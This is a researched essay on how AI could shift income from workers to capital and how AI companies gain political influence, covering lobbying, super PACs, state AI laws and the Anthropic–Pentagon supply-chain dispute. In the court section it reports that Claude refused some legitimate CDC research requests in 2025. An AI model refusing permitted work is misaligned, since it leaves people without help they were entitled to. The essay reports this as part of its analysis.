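Whether the labour share falls depends largely on how easily firms can replace workers with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital, firms increase the amount of capital they use per worker by σ per cent. In the standard model with competitive markets,

capital income ÷ labour income = A × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

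where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and A is a constant. When σ is above one, the exponent is positive, so adding capital raises capital's share of income. When σ is below one, adding capital makes labour relatively scarce and raises labour's share.

Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of income and capital per worker then quadruples. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.5, the labour share rises to 86 per cent. If σ is 1, the share stays at 60 per cent, and if σ is 2, it falls to 43 per cent. Workers still become richer in the last case, because output nearly doubles and total wages rise by 40 per cent.

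Most estimates of σ for whole economies are below one, although Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) put it at about 1.25. These estimates are based on past machines, which usually needed people to operate them. AI could raise σ by doing the operators' work too.

Automation can also lower the labour share by moving tasks from people to machines. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes an opposing "reinstatement effect", in which the economy creates complex new tasks for people. New jobs have followed automation in the past, but Carvalho doubts that this will continue. People who lost manual work to machines could move to work that required more thought, but AI may leave no such work for them.

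In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine what would happen to inequality if AI and robots could fully replace workers. As long as capital and labour complement each other, a growing stock of capital pushes wages up and returns on capital down, which limits how far the rich can pull ahead. Full replacement would remove that limit. Rich people save more of their income, so their wealth would grow faster than everyone else's. Without redistribution, Trammell and Patel conclude, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change began, or to their heirs. The richest tenth of American households already hold nearly nine-tenths of the country's shares.

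Wealth from AI may not stay concentrated, because heirs spend fortunes, divide them and give them away, and today's leading companies may fail. Workers could also keep earning income from human work that remains scarce. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people's capacity to check AI systems' work will limit growth, so pay will rise for those who can check it and accept liability for mistakes. However, they also expect AI to take over the entry-level work in which people acquire that expertise.

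AI might also reduce inequality among workers by mainly disrupting well-paid jobs, a possibility that Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) consider in *AI Adoption and Inequality*. But well-paid people tend to own more shares, so rising profits could compensate them for lower pay.

In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) considers how the loss of skilled jobs could also hurt the owners of technology. Mass production needs many customers to cover its large fixed costs, so a company that makes phones or films suffers if the middle class can no longer buy them. This gives some owners a reason to support redistribution, but the reason is weak for any single firm, which would bear the whole cost of paying its workers more and receive only a tiny part of their spending.

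### A government budget before and after

A simple example shows how much government revenue depends on economic growth when income moves from workers to owners. A hypothetical country has a national income of $1,000 billion, of which workers receive 60 per cent. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, and spends all the revenue on public services. The workers' share then falls to 20 per cent, while the economy either stays the same size or doubles.

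| $ billion | Before | Labour share falls, no growth | Labour share falls, economy doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Capital income | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Tax on wages (30%) | 180 | 60 | 120 |
| Tax on capital (20%) | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 220 | 440 |
| Part of revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| Capital tax rate needed to maintain services and workers' after-tax income | 20% | 60% | 17.5% |

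If the economy does not grow, revenue falls by only 15 per cent, because the government still taxes the income that has moved to capital. Compensating workers would cost more than the lost revenue. Their after-tax income drops from $420 billion to $140 billion, and the government would have to tax capital at 60 per cent to make up that loss while paying for the same services. If the economy doubles, a rate of 17.5 per cent is enough. If spending on services also doubles, the rate rises to 34 per cent.

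Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) also concludes that compensating workers would be very difficult at ordinary growth rates but would take surprisingly little redistribution if the economy grew by 5 to 15 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, an economy doubles in about seven years. The post adds that some workers would still have large losses even if redistribution fully made up for the fall in total labour income.

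The budget assumes that capital stays where the government can tax it. Carvalho points out that an AI company could place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it, which would shrink their taxable profits. Countries without large AI companies would be most exposed, because they would lose income tax as jobs disappeared and would struggle to tax the foreign firms whose AI had replaced the workers.

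A few large taxpayers could also bargain with the government. If five firms earned half the capital income in the no-growth case, they would supply 36 per cent of government revenue, or about 7 per cent each. The government would therefore worry if one threatened to leave. Carvalho expects governments to "strike a deal" in which the AI sector accepts higher taxes and gains power over what the state pays for. If such deals repeatedly put the firms' wishes above the public's, they would amount to economic capture.

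### Redistribution or repression

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, supply the formal model that Carvalho's essay lacks. They assume that the state represents the owners of capital and that workers can exert political pressure only by revolting. In their model, firms automate tasks to save money and ignore the effect on political stability, so they automate more than the owners as a group would like.

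A worker who stays at home receives a wage w. One who joins a revolt bears a cost c and, if it succeeds, gains a benefit b, which rises in proportion to capital income per worker. A revolt succeeds if enough workers join, but each has only a rough idea of how many that is. With these payoffs, it succeeds whenever the fraction of potential rebels it needs is below

1 − (w + c)/b

If c is zero, the wage w is 60 and the benefit b is 120, the threshold is 0.5. If automation lowers the wage to 40 and raises the benefit to 180, the threshold rises to 0.78, so the revolt can succeed even if it needs more than three-quarters of the potential rebels to join. A falling labour share therefore makes the regime less secure.

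The state can limit automation, provide public goods that workers would lose in a revolt, or pay for repression. As automation advances, the state must spend more on public goods to keep workers content, while repression costs a fixed proportion of output. As capital accumulates, the state therefore eventually chooses repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. The same holds when firms can also create new tasks for workers.

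This result shows what owners of capital would want if they already controlled the state, but not whether they would gain control. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a country that starts as a democracy, where growing capital leads the owners to support a coup. In gradual capture, the owners would have to gain control through lawful influence. Past governments have responded to displaced workers with both repression and compensation. Mexico repressed miners who feared for their jobs, whereas the United States found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

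### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine base their prediction largely on rentier states, which get their revenue from a few sources, such as oil, and depend little on their citizens' work and taxes. Oil seems to make such states less democratic. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, call Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) the landmark study. Ross analysed data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

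*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Haber and Menaldo, challenged this finding. Comparing countries with each other can mislead, because a country may have been authoritarian long before anyone found oil there, so Haber and Menaldo followed 168 countries over time, some from as early as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on resources. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry and took the profits that foreign companies had been keeping.

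If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of income depends on who receives it. Oil revenue frees a ruler from taxpayers because it goes straight to the state. AI profits go first to private companies, which the government then has to tax. The government could stop depending on its citizens for revenue and still depend on the companies. That favours capture by firms more than the personal dictatorship found in some oil states.

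Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths in childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the rate was still 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers perceive, and Oman's Sultan Qaboos faced a rebellion in the south when he took power in 1970. Their explanation is in tension with the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which a stronger threat favours repression. Oman also shows that a government can look after people well without being answerable to them.

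Norway is the clearest counterexample to the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found large oil fields in 1969. It saves its oil revenue in a public fund and still taxes its workers heavily. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) uses a formal model to show that leaders who face few limits on their power before the money arrives have little reason to accept limits afterwards. By this reasoning, established democracies would enter an AI boom in a better position than most oil states were in when their oil money arrived.

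Drago and Laine accept Norway as a best case, but they imagine a more unequal version of it in which ordinary people can no longer rise through their work. Most Norwegian adults still have jobs, so Norway is only partial evidence about such a future. No democracy has yet had an economy that didn't need most of its citizens, so we don't know whether one would last.

### Wages and jobs so far

In the third quarter of 2025, American workers received 53.8 per cent of nonfarm business output, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share was mostly above 60 per cent in the second half of the twentieth century. The International Labour Organization, using a different measure, put the global labour share at 52.4 per cent in 2024, only 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004.

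Much of the decline in the American labour share came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Economists have also blamed weaker unions, an ageing population and the growth of large firms that pay out less of their revenue in wages. The labour share moves with the business cycle, so one low quarter does not establish a trend. The figures are consistent with AI making an older decline worse, but they are not enough to separate its effect from the others.

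Drago and Laine predicted that companies would stop hiring junior office staff before dismissing anyone, and then automate progressively more senior jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested this prediction using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

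This fits the first stage of the prediction, but other causes could contribute. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose, and young programmers work in one of the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on average earnings or hours. Its data end in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

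Even a large loss of junior jobs would barely affect public finances at first, because young workers pay little tax. Government revenue is a more direct measure than job losses, and it has not yet shifted from workers to companies. In fiscal year 2024, individual income and payroll taxes brought in about 84 per cent of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11 per cent.

### Taxing AI income while people can vote

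One reply to the intelligence curse is that citizens who lost their jobs would keep their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) sets out this reply, saying that people could still elect representatives, regulate AI and direct redistribution towards those who had lost their jobs. Voters do not have to work to receive public money. Most retired people no longer work, yet rich countries spend about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions. The comparison has limits, because pensioners paid contributions when they were younger and most workers expect to retire one day. A permanently unemployed majority would have more votes than pensioners do, but the people paying to support it might think it had a weaker claim to the money.

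Voting rules can also affect how far automation goes. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) compares political systems in a model where people choose how much automation to allow. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, a system with one vote per person chooses less automation than would maximize output, while a system with one vote per dollar may choose more. The difference grows as wealth becomes more concentrated, and with American data the choice of system changes labour's share of income considerably. Real democracies fall between these two systems because wealthy people can lobby and fund campaigns.

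Drago and Laine doubt that voters would act in time. They cite *The Great Leveler*, in which the historian Walter Scheidel concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice. Carvalho adds that elites who no longer needed workers would have no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. But elites could block such measures only if they could overrule voters, so the pessimistic argument is incomplete without a separate explanation of how voters would lose their power.

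Voters could act before much income has moved. Brookings has published proposals to stop tax systems favouring machines over employees, which would remove an artificial reason to automate. Another proposal, universal basic capital, would give every citizen a stake in companies. A later government could cut a cash benefit in any budget, but it would find it harder to take away shares that citizens owned outright.

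## How do AI companies gain influence over lawmakers and regulators?

Voters can tax and regulate AI companies only through lawmakers and officials, whom the companies also try to influence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines how they do so, using 17 interviews with AI policy experts from early 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and remedies officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and campaign donations in only 4. AI companies and their investors have since spent far more on elections, so donations might come up more often today.

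Most of these experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the textbook form of capture. One of the three thought this hardly mattered because a newcomer already needs a billion dollars for a training run.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles about the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits, and counted 249 cases that fitted a pattern of corporate capture. Many involved the claim that "regulation stifles innovation", and many others involved companies breaking or stretching antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour law. But a company that says regulation stifles innovation may fail to convince anyone, so these cases are better evidence that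 companies tried to influence institutions than that they captured them.

### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the November 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not donate to candidates or coordinate with them. The table's donation figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and its spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

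| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic (half the total) |
| Raised, as reported before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
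| Candidates elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its power, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future lost most of the riskier races it spent money on. It spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

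Leading the Future's best-known success came in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, when Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, lost his race for Congress. The network spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, so money alone cannot explain the result. The victory also lost the network some support. Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

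Winning candidates did not always support what the donors wanted. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

However, election results would not show whether legislators had been deterred. One who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill and leave no record of the decision. A critic quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* argues that the network set out to intimidate lawmakers in this way. The network was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *A deal not worth making*, in the newsletter Transformer, called Fairshake's influence mostly marketing because the evidence that it had swung elections was weak. Even so, a threat can deter legislators who believe it. They probably believe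 it less since the midterms, when two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

Companies also need fewer allies to block a law than to pass one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Forty-one senators could therefore block new federal rules for AI companies even if most of Congress and most voters supported those rules.

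### Lobbying

Lobbying costs much less than elections. From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the total at $7.5 million, but the three disclosures add up to $5.79 million. Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so the figures are not exactly comparable. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter, and the largest technology companies still spend much more.

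Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Other companies lobby on AI too. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

These are small sums for companies of this size, and they pay mainly for access. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Companies can also work through trade associations, which generally oppose AI regulation and may give their largest members the most say. A trade association's position can look like an industry consensus, to which officials often defer.

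Outsiders can rarely tell what the lobbyists asked for. Disclosures list subjects and bills, but they do not show whether a company supported or opposed a given clause, or whether it got what it wanted, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. OpenAI's latest disclosure mentions antitrust protection for competitors that share information. This protection could let developers warn each other about dangerous flaws, but if lawmakers drafted it too broadly, it could also help developers coordinate against customers.

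### Setting the agenda and supplying expertise

A company that shapes which risks officials take seriously has less need to fight over the wording of a bill. Developers of general-purpose models have pushed for rules on particular uses of AI, which would place most of the duties on their customers. Some also prefer to argue about technical details. A former congressional staffer compared debating them on those details to debating strategy with the military, which knows its own statistics best and can always produce more.

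Companies' voluntary practices can become the template for a law. In 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, and several companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Experts told Wei and colleagues that such announcements set the agenda for regulation. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks. These laws add little burden for a company that already has a framework, but they also make it harder for the company to abandon the framework later.

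Officials often need the industry's help to understand what they are regulating. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise that they lack expertise and seek it from dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the rules. The companies also choose what information to withhold. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. Academics could offer officials a second opinion, but many need the industry's funding or computers for their research.

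However, businesses do not seem to dominate the evidence in the written comments that anyone can send when a US agency proposes a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm agencies with technical material. The study could not cover private meetings, where a company may have more influence and other groups cannot respond.

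### Hiring officials and threatening to leave

Companies can hire the people who write the rules. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024. Several expected them to matter more once AI laws were in force, because companies would want staff who had helped write the laws.

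Companies can also warn that strict rules will help a rival country. According to Wei and colleagues, companies regularly tell American policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China, while lobbyists in Europe ask for favourable treatment of local companies. Many officials already worry about China, so it is hard to tell how much the companies' warnings influence them.

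Companies have little leverage when they threaten to leave a state whose law covers any large developer selling there. A company that moved an office to Texas would still be subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois unless it also gave up its customers in those states. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

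### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows how much a law can change after a legislature passes it. The version passed in June 2025 barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It gave them 72 hours to report safety incidents and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups wanted a law more like California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which relies mainly on transparency. While Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign, Conway and the trade association Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her, according to The American Prospect.

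In December Hochul proposed a complete rewrite. San Francisco Public Press reports that the 455-line text copied large sections of SB 53 almost word for word. The rewrite dropped the ban on deployment and capped fines at $1 million. According to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the original bill required companies to report evidence of an increased risk of harm, but the rewrite required a report only after harm had occurred.

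Legislators won some of this back before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. They kept the 72-hour deadline, although the industry had pushed for as many as 15 days (New York Law Journal, 2025). Repeat violations now carry fines of up to $3 million, and the state will set up an office to oversee AI developers. But companies no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

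The RAISE Act comes closer to capture than most recent AI laws. The industry asked for particular changes, some of its members raised money for the governor, and she proposed much of what they had asked for. But this does not prove that she did it because of the money. She also had a legitimate reason to follow California, since companies can comply more easily with one set of rules than with two. And she defied President Trump by signing even the diluted bill, because he had warned states eight days earlier not to regulate AI. If companies captured the law, it was probably weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because New Yorkers are likely to be better off with the diluted law than with none.

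### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois modelled Senate Bill 315 on the New York and California laws but added annual audits by outside firms, which no other state required. New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without any national standard. A coalition of start-ups called the audits expensive, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), even though the bill applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

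Legislators kept the audits and passed the bill 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that they also made concessions, delaying the law from 2027 to 2028 and specifying that it gives private citizens no right to sue. They made other amendments to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that wants stronger regulation. Anthropic's representatives attended the ceremony where Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill and complained that many in Washington were "captive to special interests".

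California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and bars them from auditing companies in which they have a financial interest. Senate Bill 813 lets the state give some auditors a special credential. OpenAI supported both bills, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

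Neither law requires AI companies to be audited. If a company chooses an audit and is later sued over harm caused by its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. OpenAI therefore supported laws that would require little of it and might help it in court. But nine days after signing them, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to study stronger measures, including auditors stationed inside frontier AI companies and a "kill switch" verified by the government, so the auditing system OpenAI welcomed could become the basis for rules it had not asked for.

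### The White House accord and the companies' rivalries

On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". In Illinois, by contrast, a large developer that skips its audit could face a penalty of up to $3 million.

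Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight. That is a reasonable description of the accord, but OpenAI, one of the signatories, had urged Congress earlier the same month to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI may have signed because Congress was unlikely to act soon, or because the company preferred promises that nobody could enforce. If signatories cite the accord as a reason not to pass a law, that would support the second explanation.

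One expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies support regulation because they sincerely want to protect public safety. Another suspected that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors bear the same costs. A company could have both motives, so its support for a law does not prove capture.

AI companies also often oppose each other. Anthropic gave about $40 million to Public First while OpenAI's president was funding Public First's main opponent. OpenAI itself has supported state laws that trade associations fought. Lawmakers can learn from these disputes because each side has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case.

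But rivalry protects the public only on issues where the companies disagree. NDTV Profit notes that both super PAC networks enthusiastically promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. Neither would be an obvious supporter of a heavy tax on AI profits.

### Could AI make lobbying cheaper?

A lobbyist could ask a language model to read a long bill, find every clause that would raise a client's costs and draft an amendment to each. The model could then write a separate briefing for every legislator, with figures on local employers and arguments that fit the legislator's past votes. It could also produce thousands of public comments, worded differently so an agency could not filter them out as duplicates.

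Submitting large numbers of comments may do little to change regulations. Tran and colleagues excluded mass-comment campaigns from their study because earlier research found that they had little measurable influence on final rules. They also cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. AI could help lobbyists more by making that kind of comment easier to write. But even good comments often fail. In a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to public comments, they made no change to the binding text.

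Cheaper drafting might help small organisations more than large companies, which can already afford experts. A tenants' group or a small charity could respond to a technical rule it would once have ignored. But large companies would still have their contacts, private data and campaign money. AI developers might have a further advantage if they used models they had not yet released.

Officials can use AI to process the extra material. Tran and colleagues used Google's Gemini to extract citations from the comments, and it found 81 to 90 per cent of those that human readers had marked in a test sample. An agency could sort comments in a similar way, but it would then depend on an AI company to tell it what the public thinks, possibly about a rule that would apply to that company.

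There is little direct evidence so far that AI has changed what lobbyists achieve. Record spending does not settle the question, because AI companies might be paying more for work that still depends on people, or lobbying more because each task has become cheaper.

### Investigations and enforcement

The federal government still investigates and restricts AI companies against their wishes, which suggests that they have not captured it as a whole. The Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil demands for information about safety incidents and privacy policies, Infobae reports. In June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). More investigations may follow from Congress. After the midterms, Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives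 would have to plant forests to supply the paper for all the subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026).

An investigation may still end without a penalty. One expert told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had sometimes broken rules for ten years because enforcement agencies did not understand what was happening or lacked the capacity to act. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's in 2028, so nobody yet knows how strictly officials will enforce them.

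New York will charge AI developers a fee when they register with its new office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). The fee could pay for technical staff, and because it is compulsory, a developer cannot withhold it to punish the office for a strict decision. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law, and private citizens cannot sue, so a company that persuaded the attorney general not to act would have little to fear from it.

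## What changes when governments depend on a few AI suppliers?

Governments also buy from AI companies, and a customer that cannot do without a product is badly placed to refuse what the supplier asks. This dependence can develop without any lobbying. Suppose an agency rebuilds its work around an AI system that assesses disability claims and stops replacing assessors who leave. It would then negotiate its next contract from a weak position, because it would have fewer staff who could assess claims without the system.

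### Switching suppliers and judging their advice

A supplier's bargaining power depends partly on how much it would cost the customer to leave. If a rival offers a government agency an equally good system for $10 million a year, but switching would cost $15 million in new software, training and checks, the move adds $3 million a year over a five-year contract. The present supplier can therefore charge up to $13 million a year before leaving would save the agency money. It could instead keep its price at $10 million and ask for other concessions, such as a clause that stops the agency from publishing the system's error rate. If the agency already ran some of its work on the rival's system and could move the rest for $2 million, the supplier could charge only $400,000 a year more than the rival.

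Losing the ability to judge a system's advice is a separate problem, and a second supplier does not solve it. If nobody at the agency can tell whether the system rejected the right claims, the agency may be able to change suppliers cheaply but cannot judge which supplier's system is better. It has to choose by price or by the sellers' own test results, much as the SEC relied on the banks' own capital figures. An agency with excellent analysts may have the opposite problem: it can judge which system is better but cannot afford to move its data.

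Auditors have found evidence of both problems, although the evidence on lock-in mostly concerns older software. In November 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reported on software licences that restrict where customers can run a program. Officials at five of the six agencies it examined said such licences had raised their cloud costs or limited their choice of cloud provider. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023, and 70 per cent of those that answered said a lack of skills was a barrier to adopting AI. Bodies that lack these skills will probably also struggle to judge a supplier's advice.

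### Cheap offers and the number of suppliers

Because switching suppliers is expensive, a supplier can afford to charge very little at first. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year of their AI assistants for $1. Google followed at 47 cents and xAI at 42 cents. The companies may have wanted publicity, or users who would later press their agencies to renew at full price. The offers could also help agencies avoid lock-in, but only if they try several products before rebuilding their work around one.

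A government can sign contracts with several AI companies and still depend on one. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's AI office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yet Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said it had been a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

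### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used a special version called Claude Gov. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy let the department use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

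Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

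On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments that needed to phase them out six months to do so. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and others dropped Claude within days. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did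 not know how much of its work relied on Claude.

On 2 March, Michael wrote a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day, under two laws. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a new contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the two laws involved send disputes to different courts. The courts reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

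| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is malice required? | Yes, and Anthropic had shown none | No |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
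| Result | Designation and both bans unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts interpreted different statutes. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice. It held that the statute it was applying did not require malice, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

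The courts disagreed about how much the evidence proved. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court gave these refusals little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. The appeals court treated them as evidence that Claude might fail during a military operation. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court still considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

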